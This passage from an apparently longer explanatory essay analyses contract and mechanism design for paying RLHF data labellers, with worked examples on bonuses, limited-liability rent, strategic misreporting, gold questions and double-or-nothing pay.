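The auction's results hold only if reaching the target never costs more with a noisier agency, once the buyer includes the allowance for rent. So if the buyer has no prior reason to expect one agency to be better than another, the noisiest one wins. This makes sense if errors are random and independent, as the model assumes, because more labels then average them out. It makes less sense for a legal question that most non-lawyers get wrong in the same way, since even 1,500 labels would mostly repeat the same mistake. The labellers also have to know their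 own error rates. An established agency may know its rate, but a newcomer to a platform probably doesn't.

An alternative is to estimate labellers' skill from their work and pay them for it afterwards. Wang and Ipeirotis (2013), in *A Framework for Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing*, consider platforms where verifying an answer can cost about as much as producing it. A scheme they developed with Foster Provost pays labellers according to how much they contribute to the accuracy of the final labels, so someone who answers by flipping a coin would earn nothing. Under this scheme, pay can differ a great deal between labellers with similar accuracy. A majority vote of three independent labellers who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time, about the same as one labeller who is right 90% of the time, so the better labeller's answer is worth about three times as much.

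Paying labellers for their contribution means they don't have to declare their skill. It also rewards effort, since a labeller whose accuracy slips from 90% to 80% would lose about two-thirds of their pay. But contribution is hard to measure, so Garg and colleagues prefer an auction. A buyer who overestimates a labeller's accuracy will buy too few labels to reach the target, and one who underestimates it will buy more than necessary.

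### Misreporting to steer the model

The labellers discussed so far care only about money and effort. Some labellers may also care about how the model behaves, and misreport to push it towards their own views. This problem differs from carelessness because these labellers may be skilled, attentive and happy with their pay.

Suppose ten people rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Nine say 4 and the tenth wants 6. An honest answer from the tenth person makes the average 4.2, but answering 10 raises it to 4.6, which is closer to what they want. Preference labels are less direct, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar incentive. When labellers judge by different standards and the developer pools their answers, standard training amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points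 for each rival ranked below it. Voters can therefore help their favourite by ranking its strongest competitor last.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who receive no payments and care only about the final model. A training method is strategyproof if honest labelling is best for each person whatever the others do. The paper shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof, and that under one of them a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, one person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

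Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with *k* labellers can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction, however much data it has. With ten labellers, that is a tenth. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter works badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two options works badly if everyone dislikes both. Labellers who mostly agree would lose much less than this worst case.

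Their own method produces a better model but leaves labellers with a small incentive to lie. The developer estimates each labeller's preferences separately, as a set of weights on features such as politeness or length, along with a margin of error. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic values within the margins. Using the median discourages exaggeration. In the ten-person example, the median is 4 whether the tenth person says 6 or 10.

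The bound on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so four times as many comparisons halve it. But the guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature independently, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot because more detail usually means a longer answer. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One part of the bound on lost quality grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubles, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons to keep this part constant, which means eight times as many in total.

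Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which ways of combining people's preferences are strategyproof in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, setting aside the problem of estimating those preferences from noisy labels. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face, counting only which side each person is on. Another is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. Under either method, people gain nothing by exaggerating, and if everyone agrees, the model does what they want. Voting ignores how strongly people feel, so six people who slightly prefer one answer outvote four who find it appalling.

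The developer could also charge people for trying to move the result. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) designs charges that make honest reporting each person's best choice whatever others report, and suggests them for agencies that can impose costs, for example through taxes. Limited liability prevents a company that hires labellers from collecting a charge larger than their pay, and even a smaller charge would have to leave the job worth taking.

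Ordinary bonuses discourage misreporting only on questions with known answers. With the $7.50 bonus, a labeller who reverses every careful answer lowers their chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.1 and loses $6 in expected pay. Someone who wants to influence the model's politics can avoid this loss by answering the factual questions correctly and misreporting only on the contested ones. These papers prove what a strategic labeller could achieve, but they do not show that many labellers are strategic. In a large pool, one person's labels have so little influence that there is hardly any reason to misreport. Strategic misreporting is a more plausible concern in a small panel of experts with strong opinions.

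### Careful, honest and still a problem

Incentive compatibility is defined relative to the behaviour the buyer wants, and buyers aren't always clear about what that is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a labeller can have. Under "extension", labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under "evidence", they provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what the public thinks. Under "authority", they represent the public and have some right to decide how the model behaves.

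In the running example, one careful labeller in ten gives a wrong answer and misses the bonus. This is consistent with incentive compatibility, which concerns the choice the labeller makes beforehand. But it means the buyer can't conclude from a wrong answer that the labeller was careless. If half of all labellers are careful, one in six wrong answers comes from a careful labeller, so a buyer who suspends people after a single mistake will suspend some careful ones.

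It is harder to motivate a labeller who lacks the necessary knowledge. If careful work raises their chance of being right only from 0.5 to 0.6, the bonus would have to be $30 to make care worthwhile. At $7.50 they do better by guessing, and the buyer may mistake their lack of knowledge for laziness. A $30 bonus would make them careful, but they would still be wrong 40% of the time, so the buyer would do better to train them or give them other work.

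When a buyer pays labellers for matching each other, a labeller who knows they hold a minority view can earn more by answering dishonestly. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, the rest prefer B, and each labeller is compared with another chosen at random who answers honestly. A labeller who prefers B matches 40% of the time by answering B and 60% of the time by answering A. The buyer could instead ask which answer most people would prefer. The labeller could then honestly answer A, but the buyer would no longer learn that they prefer B.

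Whether that loss matters depends on the labeller's role. OpenAI said its InstructGPT project, which Coyne classes as extension, was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences, and agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against applicants. For that purpose a dissenting label is an error, and paying for agreement with the researchers makes sense. If the labels are meant to show what the public prefers, or to give the public a say, Coyne recommends against judging labellers by whether they match the designers' answers or each other's. Paying labellers by those measures would have the same fault, because it would teach them to hide the disagreement the buyer wants to record.

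Suppose a buyer instructs labellers to prefer the more detailed answer, and the resulting model is long-winded. The contract was incentive compatible and the labellers did what it rewarded, so the fault lies in the buyer's instructions. A larger bonus would only make labellers follow those instructions more closely.

Vague instructions can lead careful, honest labellers to disagree because they are answering different questions. InstructGPT's labellers had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could reasonably have wondered whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of these words. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why labellers often agree so little. A buyer who mistakes such disagreement for a lack of effort will raise the bonus when the guidelines need rewriting.

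Labellers are often the first to notice that a guideline is wrong, but reporting errors takes time, and a bonus for matching the buyer's answers doesn't reward it. If the buyer's answer follows the bad guideline, a labeller who departs from it loses the bonus. The buyer could pay for useful error reports, but would then have to judge which ones are useful.

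## Solving both constraints together: base pay, bonus and rent

A buyer who wants careful work needs a contract that makes the job worth taking and care worth the effort. Many contracts do both, and the buyer prefers the cheapest. Its cost depends mostly on the labeller's alternatives and how well the buyer can check the work.

### The buyer's problem

Economists start with an imaginary buyer who can see exactly how the labeller works. This buyer chooses both the behaviour and the pay, and only has to get the labeller to accept:

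maximise E[value of the labels − pay], subject to individual rationality.

Economists call the solution the first best. In the running example, a labeller with a $10 outside option needs $14 for careful work and $11 for careless work. The buyer therefore asks for careful work if it makes the batch worth at least $3 more, and pays the $14 only if the labeller works carefully.

A real buyer chooses only the pay, and the labeller then chooses how to work:

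maximise E[value of the labels − pay], subject to individual rationality and incentive compatibility.

The solution to this problem is called the second best. It can't leave the buyer better off than the first best, because it must satisfy an extra constraint. Liu and colleagues judge contracts by the gap between the two.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard way to find the second best. For each way of working, the buyer finds the cheapest contract that makes it the labeller's best choice, then picks the one that leaves the most profit. No such contract exists if some mix of other behaviours produces the same results with less effort on average, because the labeller will always prefer the mix. For example, if people are evenly split between two chatbot answers, a careful labeller and one who flips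 a coin will each pick the first answer half the time, so no bonus that depends only on this choice can reward care.

In the running example, the buyer checks one answer and pays a base *w* plus a bonus *b* if the answer is right. To get careful work as cheaply as possible, the buyer minimises expected pay, *w* + 0.9*b*, subject to three constraints:

- individual rationality: *w* + 0.9*b* − 4 ≥ outside option
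- incentive compatibility: 0.9*b* − 4 ≥ 0.5*b* − 1
- limited liability: *w* ≥ 0 and *w* + *b* ≥ 0

Incentive compatibility still requires a bonus of at least $7.50. With a $10 outside option, individual rationality requires expected pay of at least $14. A $7.50 bonus is worth 0.9 × $7.50 = $6.75 to a careful labeller, so the base has to be $7.25. The labeller gets $14.75 if the checked answer is right and $7.25 if it is wrong.

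The buyer pays $14 on average, the same as in the first best, so being unable to see the labeller's effort loses the buyer nothing. Other contracts do equally well. The buyer could raise the bonus to $10 and cut the base to $5 or, at the extreme, pay a bonus of about $15.56 and no base. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* makes the same point, that one checked answer is enough for people who care only about expected money.

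### Rent from limited liability

If the labeller's outside option is worth only $2, perhaps because there is little other work nearby, careful work is worth taking for an expected $6. The bonus still has to be $7.50, whatever the outside option. To bring expected pay down to $6, the buyer would have to set the base at −$0.75, which means collecting 75 cents from the labeller after a wrong answer.

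Limited liability forbids this, so the lowest possible base is zero. Expected pay is then $6.75, which is 75 cents more than the labeller needs to accept. The buyer can't recover this rent by cutting the bonus, because the labeller would start guessing. In the previous section, skilled labellers earned a rent by concealing their low costs. Here the buyer knows the labeller's costs but has to pay a rent to prevent guessing.

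The rent exists because guessing also pays. A careless labeller gets the bonus half the time and nets 0.5 × $7.50 − $1 = $2.75, so careful work has to net at least that much. Anyone with an outside option below $2.75 therefore gets the same contract, and those with the worst alternatives gain the most from it. Someone with an outside option of zero would keep a rent of $2.75, while someone with an outside option of $3 would get no rent, because the pay needed to make them accept is already large enough to include the bonus.

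### How better checking can lower pay

The buyer can also reduce the rent by using a check that is harder to pass by guessing. Suppose the buyer checks ten answers and pays the bonus if at least eight are right. A careful labeller passes with probability 0.930 and a careless one with probability 0.055. The bonus needed to make care worthwhile falls to $3 / (0.930 − 0.055), or about $3.43. A careful labeller's expected bonus is then about $3.19, so a base of $2.81 brings expected pay to $6.

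| Outside option | Check | Base | Bonus | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | One answer | $7.25 | $7.50 | $14.00 | $0 |
| $2, if the buyer could charge for wrong answers | One answer | −$0.75 | $7.50 | $6.00 | $0 |
| $2, with limited liability | One answer | $0 | $7.50 | $6.75 | $0.75 |
| $2, with limited liability | At least eight of ten | $2.81 | $3.43 | $6.00 | $0 |

The labeller works carefully under all four contracts, so moving from one check to ten doesn't improve the labels in this example. It only transfers 75 cents from the labeller to the buyer, who has to pay for the extra checks. Two checks would be enough to remove the rent if the labeller had to get both right, because guessers would pass only a quarter of the time. A minimum wage might well rule out the last three of the four contracts.

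In general, if careful labellers pass with probability *p* and careless ones with probability *q*, the bonus costs the buyer an average of

3 / (1 − *q*/*p*).

With one check, *q*/*p* is about 0.56 and the bonus costs $6.75. With ten checks, the ratio falls to about 0.06 and the bonus costs $3.19, close to the labeller's $3 cost of taking care.

Labellers with good alternatives have no rent to lose, so if they care only about expected money, the buyer saves nothing by checking them more closely. The buyer has a financial reason to check labellers with the worst alternatives most closely, even if they are no more likely than others to cut corners. Even labellers who have always done honest work may reasonably object to more checking, since it can lower their pay.

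In *Monitoring versus incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2001) consider workers who care only about expected money and have limited liability. They show that the employer monitors less and uses stronger incentives if it can impose larger losses on them. The table has a simple version of this result. If the buyer could charge 75 cents for a wrong answer, one check would be enough to get careful work for $6. Since it can't, it has to check more answers or pay the rent.

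### Jobs designed to avoid paying rent

A buyer can also avoid the rent by giving up on careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA, develop a model of this choice. A worker chooses high or low effort. High effort always produces good output, while low effort produces it with probability *q*. The worker has limited liability, so the firm can get high effort only by paying

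max{(extra cost of high effort) / (1 − *q*), outside option + cost of high effort}

when the output is good and nothing when it is bad. The first term is the pay needed for incentive compatibility and the second is the pay needed for individual rationality. If the first is larger, the worker gets a rent.

The firm can instead pay a flat wage that just compensates workers for low effort and for giving up their outside option. Fahn and colleagues call this a bad job, and one that rewards high effort a good job. They assume that high effort always adds more value than the pay needed to compensate workers for it, so good jobs create more total value. But the firm has to share some of this value with workers who have poor alternatives, so it may prefer to offer a bad job and keep all of the smaller value it creates.

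In the running example, suppose careful work is worth $3.50 more to the buyer than careless work and costs the labeller $3 more, so care creates 50 cents of value. With a $10 outside option, the buyer must pay $14 for care or $11 for carelessness, and chooses care. With a $2 outside option and one check, the buyer must pay $6.75 for care or $3 for carelessness, a difference of $3.75. Asking for care would leave the buyer 25 cents worse off, so it offers $3 flat and lets the labeller guess. The buyer switches at an outside option of $2.25. Just above that, labellers are asked for careful work and earn a rent of up to 50 cents, while just below it they are paid to guess and earn no rent.

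Fahn and colleagues then add AI tools to their model. Citing studies of writing, customer support and other jobs, they assume that the tools make all work easier, but passable work most of all. This widens the gap in cost between high and low effort, so high effort requires a larger reward. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of careful labelling from $4 to $3.60 and of careless labelling from $1 to 20 cents. For the labeller with a $2 outside option, the bonus has to rise from $7.50 to $8.50 and expected pay from $6.75 to $7.65, while the pay needed to hire the labeller for careless work falls from $3 to $2.20.

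If care is worth $5 to the buyer, it was worth paying for before AI but no longer is. The labeller loses the 75-cent rent, and the buyer loses too, because it saves $4.55 in pay but gives up $5 in quality. Both would be better off without the tool. But Fahn and colleagues point out that firms often can't stop workers from using AI, and at any rate of pay, each worker gains by using it.

Fahn and colleagues also extend the model to a whole labour market, where a worker's outside option depends on what other firms offer. If most firms offer good jobs, workers have better alternatives, which gives each firm more reason to offer good jobs too. The reverse holds when most firms offer bad jobs. They conclude that unemployment benefits and other policies that improve workers' alternatives can make the economy more productive as well as redistribute income.

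This theoretical argument treats the chance that careless work passes as fixed, but a buyer can often change it. In the AI example, requiring two checked answers to be right would remove the rent and bring the pay for careful work down to $5.60. The buyer would then choose care as long as the second check cost less than $1.60. So the model probably applies best to work that is expensive to check. This includes much expert labelling, but experts tend to have good outside options, which makes a bad job less likely. The labellers most at risk are those with few alternatives doing work that is hard to check, such as preference labelling in places where jobs are scarce.

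### Why risk makes bonuses costly

So far we have assumed that the labeller cares only about expected pay. A risk-averse labeller also needs a premium for uncertain pay, and any bonus makes pay uncertain.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), which explains the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström the Nobel prize in economics, compares this problem to car insurance. Full insurance would protect drivers from bad luck but might make them careless, so insurers make drivers pay part of each loss. Employers face the same trade-off. They can usually bear risk more easily than their workers, so a fixed salary would be best if workers would be careful without an incentive. Linking pay to performance encourages effort but makes workers' income depend partly on luck.

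The square-root utility function from the section on individual rationality illustrates the cost. Suppose that, with a $10 outside option, a guaranteed $14 is just enough to make careful work worth taking, and a guaranteed $11 is just enough for careless work. The utilities of these payments are √14 ≈ 3.742 and √11 ≈ 3.317, so careful work requires 0.425 more utility. With one check, the utility of being right must exceed the utility of being wrong by 0.425 / 0.4, or about 1.06. The cheapest contract that does this pays about $7.76 for a wrong answer and $14.81 for a right one, which averages $14.10.

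The buyer therefore pays a premium of 10 cents over the first best. The premium was $1.56 under the earlier section's contract, which paid nothing for a wrong answer. Most of the difference comes from the base pay, which acts as insurance. If the buyer checks ten answers and requires eight to be correct, the premium drops to under 2 cents, because the bonus is smaller and careful labellers rarely miss it. With a worse check, which careless labellers pass 70% of the time, the premium rises to about 41 cents.

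A worse check thus requires a larger bonus and a larger premium, and at some point care is no longer worth paying for. This helps explain why, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports, pay should depend less on performance when effort is harder to observe. The Academy also describes Holmström and Steven Shavell's finding that pay should depend on anything that helps reveal effort. For example, a manager's bonus should depend on how the firm's share price did compared with those of similar firms, which filters out luck that affected all of them. For labelling, this suggests adjusting the pass mark when a batch turns out to be unusually hard.

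### When labellers can vary their care

Treating work as either careful or careless is a simplification. A labeller can also read most items properly and guess the rest, and this changes which contract works best.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study workers who can choose among only a few levels of effort. The employer observes *n* separate signals of quality, such as *n* checked answers. Under a binary contract, which pays a base and a single bonus, the shortfall from the first best shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, roughly in proportion to e^(−*kn*), where *k* is larger if the signals distinguish the levels of effort more clearly. No contract can improve on this rate. Under a linear contract, where pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/*n*.

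In their numerical example, getting a worker to make an effort costs 16.1 units of money in the first best. With 20 signals, the best linear contract costs about 0.65 units more than that, while a good binary contract costs less than 0.004 more. The binary contract needs a lenient pass mark to come this close, only a little above what a careless worker would score on average. Careful workers then almost never miss the bonus, so they bear hardly any risk. Frick and colleagues cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common practice was to award them to between 75% and 100% of workers.

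A lenient pass mark works badly if labellers can adjust their effort gradually. Suppose the buyer checks 100 answers and sets the pass mark at 65. This works nearly perfectly if labellers can only be fully careful or fully careless, because careful ones almost always pass, careless ones pass about once in 600 tries, and a bonus of $3.01 makes care worthwhile.

Suppose the labeller can choose what share of the items to label carefully, and the effort cost rises steadily from $1 for none to $4 for all. The labeller does best by being careful with about 55% of them. They then get about 72% of the answers right, still pass about 95% of the time, and are roughly $1.20 better off than if they had been careful throughout, because more care hardly improves the chance of passing. Even in the earlier example with ten checks, a labeller could gain about 2 cents by being slightly less careful.

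The buyer can respond by raising the pass mark. With a mark of 85 and a bonus of $3.13, full care becomes the best choice again. But a fully careful labeller now misses the bonus 4% of the time through bad luck, and a risk-averse one wants compensation for that risk.

Liu and colleagues calculate the shortfall caused by this trade-off when labellers can choose any level of quality. They assume that labellers are risk-averse, that each further improvement takes at least as much effort as the last, and that the ideal quality is below perfect. Under these assumptions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for binary contracts and 1/*n* for linear ones. They also prove that no contract can make it shrink faster than 1/*n*. Frick and colleagues had left this case open, although they expected the shortfall to shrink more slowly than exponentially.

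| Levels of effort available | Shortfall, binary contract | Shortfall, linear contract |
|---|---|---|
| A few | Exponentially small in *n* | Order 1/*n* |
| Any level | Order 1/√(*n* log *n*) | Order 1/*n* |

If the buyer increases the number of checks from 100 to 400, the shortfall falls to about a quarter of its original size under a linear contract, but only to a little under half under a binary contract. These rates apply when the number of checks is large. With just a few checks, either contract could be cheaper.

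Binary contracts do worse because labellers lower their effort towards the pass mark. Extra care raises a labeller's expected pay only if it might turn a fail into a pass, so the incentive is strongest at the mark and fades on either side. Labellers settle a little above it, where one more careful answer is no longer worth the effort. With more checks, their scores depend less on luck, so they can settle closer to the mark. In Liu and colleagues' proof, this distance shrinks in proportion to √(log *n* / *n*). The smaller margin offsets much of the benefit of better measurement, so the risk of missing the bonus falls slowly.

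In the running example, the buyer could use a linear contract that pays 7.5 cents for each of the 100 checked answers that is right. Every additional careful answer is then worth the same to the labeller, however many they have already got right, so there is no target after which they can ease off. Luck also averages out over the 100 answers. A careful labeller's pay typically varies by about 22 cents, compared with $2.25 when a $7.50 bonus depends on a single answer.

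But linear contracts don't reduce the rent. At 7.5 cents an answer, a careful labeller expects 90 × 7.5 cents = $6.75, the same as with one check. So someone with a $2 outside option keeps the 75 cents of rent however many answers the buyer checks. A buyer whose labellers have poor alternatives may therefore prefer a pass mark, even if it leads to some coasting.

Liu and colleagues argue that quality in labelling is naturally continuous, and this seems right for ordinary lapses of attention. But some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to do the work or submit random answers. A lenient pass mark deters that kind of cheating cheaply, while proportional pay is better at keeping honest labellers attentive. A buyer worried about both problems could combine the two schemes.

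### Known costs, one period and rational choice

These solutions assume the buyer knows what care costs the labeller. At a bonus of exactly $7.50, a labeller whose extra cost is $3.01 instead of $3 will guess. Dütting and colleagues list this sensitivity among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts. With a $10 outside option, the buyer can guard against it without raising expected pay, by increasing the bonus and lowering the base. But with a $2 outside option the base is already zero, so each extra dollar of bonus adds 90 cents to expected pay.

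If costs differ between labellers, the buyer has to design the contract for the highest-cost labeller it wants to keep. For the previous section's two groups, with costs of $4 and $8, a base of $2.25 and a bonus of $17.50 get careful work from both, and the lower-cost group keeps its $4 rent.

Dütting and colleagues also describe a case for linear contracts when the buyer doesn't know all the ways people could do the work. Under fairly broad assumptions, paying a fixed share of the value produced gives the buyer the highest worst-case profit. But in one of their examples, where the probabilities and costs are known, the best linear contract earns the buyer 3, while the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. A buyer of labels would have to use measured accuracy instead of value, since it can't tell what one person's labels are worth.

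The calculations also treat each batch as the only one. In practice, labellers often work carefully because they hope for more work. Frick and colleagues note that a flat wage with the threat of dismissal is much like a binary contract. In the running example, if one wrong answer ends the relationship, future work must be worth $7.50 more than the labeller's alternatives to replace the bonus. So the threat works only if future jobs pay a rent, because a labeller who could do just as well elsewhere loses nothing by being dismissed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a further limit, identified by Holmström in 1982, which is that career concerns can make people work too hard when they are starting out and too little later.

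Labellers may also adjust their effort during a batch. If the bonus requires eight correct answers out of ten checked, someone who knows that their first eight were right can guess the rest. Frick and colleagues show that a buyer can deal with this by testing each stage of the work separately and paying the bonus only to labellers who pass every stage. But the more often labellers can adjust their effort, the more data the buyer needs.

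The models also assume that labellers work out their best response to the contract. To settle just above a pass mark, a labeller has to know the mark and roughly how accurate their own work is. Many workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found their metrics unclear, so they probably couldn't aim just above the mark even if they wanted to. A buyer could keep the mark secret to prevent this, but labellers would then find it harder to judge whether the job is worth taking. Other labellers would be careful even without a bonus, and some economists argue that close monitoring can weaken that motivation by making people feel controlled.

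Labelling also involves more than one kind of effort. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can backfire when some parts of a job are easier to measure than others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of teachers who neglect creativity because their pay depends on test scores. A labeller with a large bonus for matching known answers might likewise rush the written explanations that nobody scores. If those explanations matter enough to the buyer, a smaller bonus or even flat pay could be better than the $7.50 bonus the formula gives.

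## Checking labellers against known answers or against themselves

The bonuses in the last two sections depend on comparing a labeller's answers with correct ones the buyer already has. The buyer has to find questions with known answers, hide them among the real work and decide how much to pay a labeller who gets some right, gets some wrong and leaves others blank. This is manageable for a task like transcribing number plates. Preference labels are much harder to check, so a buyer may do better to test whether each labeller's answers are consistent with one another.

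### Gold questions

A gold question is a task whose answer the buyer already knows, perhaps from asking experts. The buyer mixes gold questions at random into a batch of tasks. Labellers know that the batch contains gold questions but not which ones they are. The buyer compares each labeller's answers to the gold questions with the known answers and bases the pay on how well they match. The remaining answers become the training data.

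*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two criteria for a usable gold question: its answer must be certain, and it must look like the ordinary tasks. If careful people split evenly on a question, it can't be used to tell careful labellers from those who guess. To see why gold questions must look ordinary, suppose the batch in the running example has 100 items and the labeller can spot the ten gold ones. The labeller can then earn the full bonus by taking care over those ten and guessing the rest, which takes 30 cents of extra effort instead of $3.

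These criteria conflict because ordinary batches contain difficult items, while a buyer who picks gold questions with certain answers will mostly get easy ones. A labeller who skims may get the easy items right and the difficult ones wrong, so gold questions probably reward only as much care as easy items need.

To find gold questions among preference comparisons, the paper uses a reward model, a scoring model that developers fit to people's preferences. The model estimates the probability *p* that people prefer the first answer. The item's certainty is 2 × |*p* − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. The buyer takes the items with the highest certainty and asks experts to remove the bad ones. On most of the six datasets tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the items in the top tenth by certainty. Experts are still necessary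 because an error rate of even a few per cent is high for an answer key.

The paper recommends using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred. If there are only a handful, labellers who share information could work out which questions are gold. The buyer can also make new gold questions by altering items that people have already labelled.

### Double or nothing

If a buyer pays for each correct answer to a gold question and nothing for a wrong one, a labeller who doesn't know the answer should guess. The buyer might prefer a blank, which does less damage to the data than a random label. Shah and Zhou (*Double or Nothing*, 2014) add an "I'm not sure" option and look for a payment rule that gets people to use it honestly. The buyer chooses a confidence threshold *T* and wants labellers to answer only when their confidence is above it.

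Under their rule, pay starts at a small sum. Each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1/*T*, each skipped one leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong one reduces it to the minimum. In their example, *T* is ½, there are three gold questions and the minimum is zero, so pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer:

| Result on the three gold questions | Pay |
|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
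| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

Answering a question multiplies a labeller's expected pay by *p*/*T*, where *p* is their confidence that the answer is right and *T* is the threshold, so answering raises expected pay exactly when *p* is greater than *T*. At a threshold of ½, answering when 70% sure raises expected pay by 40%, and answering when 30% sure lowers it by 40%. Because pay is a product, this holds whatever the labeller does on the other questions. On a yes-or-no question, a labeller's best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the threshold has to be higher than ½ to give anyone a reason to skip.

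Other rules also lead to honest skipping. For example, the buyer could add up payments of a third of 80 cents for each right answer, half that for each skipped one and nothing for each wrong one. But Shah and Zhou prove that double or nothing is the only rule that both makes honest skipping the labeller's best choice and satisfies an axiom they call "no free lunch": a labeller who gets every attempted gold question wrong receives the minimum.

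The proof starts from a labeller whose confidence is exactly *T* and who must therefore be indifferent between answering and skipping. For any given results on the other gold questions, this requires

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

If the minimum payment is zero, then by the axiom, someone who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest is paid nothing. If they instead answer one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, and since pay can't be negative, both payments on the left must be zero too. They therefore get nothing even if that answer is right, and repeating the argument shows that the same holds for any number of right answers. Since any error means zero pay, the equation reduces to (pay if right) = (pay if skipped)/*T*, which is the rule.

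The axiom sounds mild but leads to a harsh rule that deters guessers well. Someone who answers three two-option gold questions at random expects 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under double or nothing. Shah and Zhou show that no rule under which labellers skip honestly pays random guessers less. A labeller who skips everything also gets 10 cents. The buyer has to pay something for this, because if skipping everything earned only the minimum, a labeller who knew nothing would lose nothing by guessing.

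### What the gamble does to individual rationality

Shah and Zhou's model leaves out effort and the outside option, but applying the rule to the running example includes both. Suppose *T* is ⅔, there is no base pay and a careful labeller is 90% sure of every answer. With three gold questions, they get the top payment with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and otherwise nothing. For careful work to pay the necessary $14 on average, the top payment has to be $19.20. The interim constraint then holds, but the ex post constraint fails for more than a quarter of careful labellers.

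It would also be easy to abuse. Marking every question "I'm not sure" takes perhaps a minute and earns (⅔)³ of the top payment, or $5.69. The labeller can then spend the hour on the outside option and finish with $15.69, compared with $10 after effort for careful work. To make careful work at least as attractive, the buyer has to raise the top payment to $32.36. Alternatively, the buyer could use more gold questions, which makes skipping nearly worthless but the gamble much worse.

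| Gold questions | Top payment needed | Chance that a careful labeller gets it | Average pay for careful work | Pay for skipping everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $32.36 | 73% | $23.59 | $9.59 |
| 10 | $42.25 | 35% | $14.73 | $0.73 |

With ten gold questions, average pay is close to the first best of $14, but about two in three careful labellers get nothing. The risk-averse labeller from earlier sections, whose utility is the square root of pay, would value this gamble no more than a certain $5.14 and would turn it down. They would accept only if the top payment were about $115, which would raise average pay to $40. Base pay solved most of this problem in the previous section by insuring labellers, but it works less well here because people who skip everything would collect it too.

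Shah and Zhou think it reasonable to ignore risk because their tasks last a few minutes and pay tens of cents. Someone who does a hundred of these a day will earn close to the average. That seems right for such tasks, but not for an expert who does one long batch a week. They also give a version for risk-averse labellers, in which each correct answer multiplies utility rather than money. With square-root utility and the same 80-cent maximum, pay would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each correct answer. This restores the incentive to skip honestly if the buyer knows the labeller's utility function, but a single mistake still loses the whole bonus.

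The buyer's answer key may also contain mistakes. If 2% of its answers are wrong, a labeller who answers ten gold questions correctly will still lose everything about 18% of the time.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in 2013 on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers could not skip questions and earned a fixed sum per correct gold answer, and another 35 worked under double or nothing. A third group of 35 could also mark answers as "moderately sure", which put less of the bonus at stake. All workers also received a few cents of fixed pay.

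Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and total pay was similar or lower in most tasks. The slides *Double or Nothing* report a reduction in errors of 75% for the bridge task, where workers skipped 20% of the questions, and 60% for the dog task, where they skipped 25%. Some of this reduction is automatic, because people skip questions they would have got wrong. Shah and Zhou therefore also combined several workers' answers by majority vote, and found fewer errors in most cases even though they had fewer answers to combine.

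However, the experiment introduced a new button and a new payment rule at the same time, and some workers would probably have used the button honestly without any bonus. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and don't expect people to understand such a rule fully over a few small tasks. They doubt that moderately different sums would have changed the results much, which suggests that the results provide little evidence about the exact incentives.

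### Why preference labels are hard to check

A gold question needs a certain answer, and many preference comparisons don't have one. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and the buyer checks the labeller's choice against that of an expert who is as likely as anyone else to prefer A. A careful labeller agrees with the expert with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and one who flips a coin agrees with probability 0.5. In the running example, care costs an extra $3, so a bonus for agreeing on one item would have to be $3 / 0.02 = $150. If 95% of people preferred A, careful labellers would agree with the expert 90.5% of the time and the bonus would be $7.41.

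An expert can make up for weak evidence by checking more answers. Liu and colleagues calculate how many it takes to tell a labeller who is careful with every item from one who is careful with, say, 80% of them. The checker can make two mistakes, passing the second labeller or failing the first. Liu and colleagues prove that the probabilities of these mistakes add up to at least

½e^(−*nD*),

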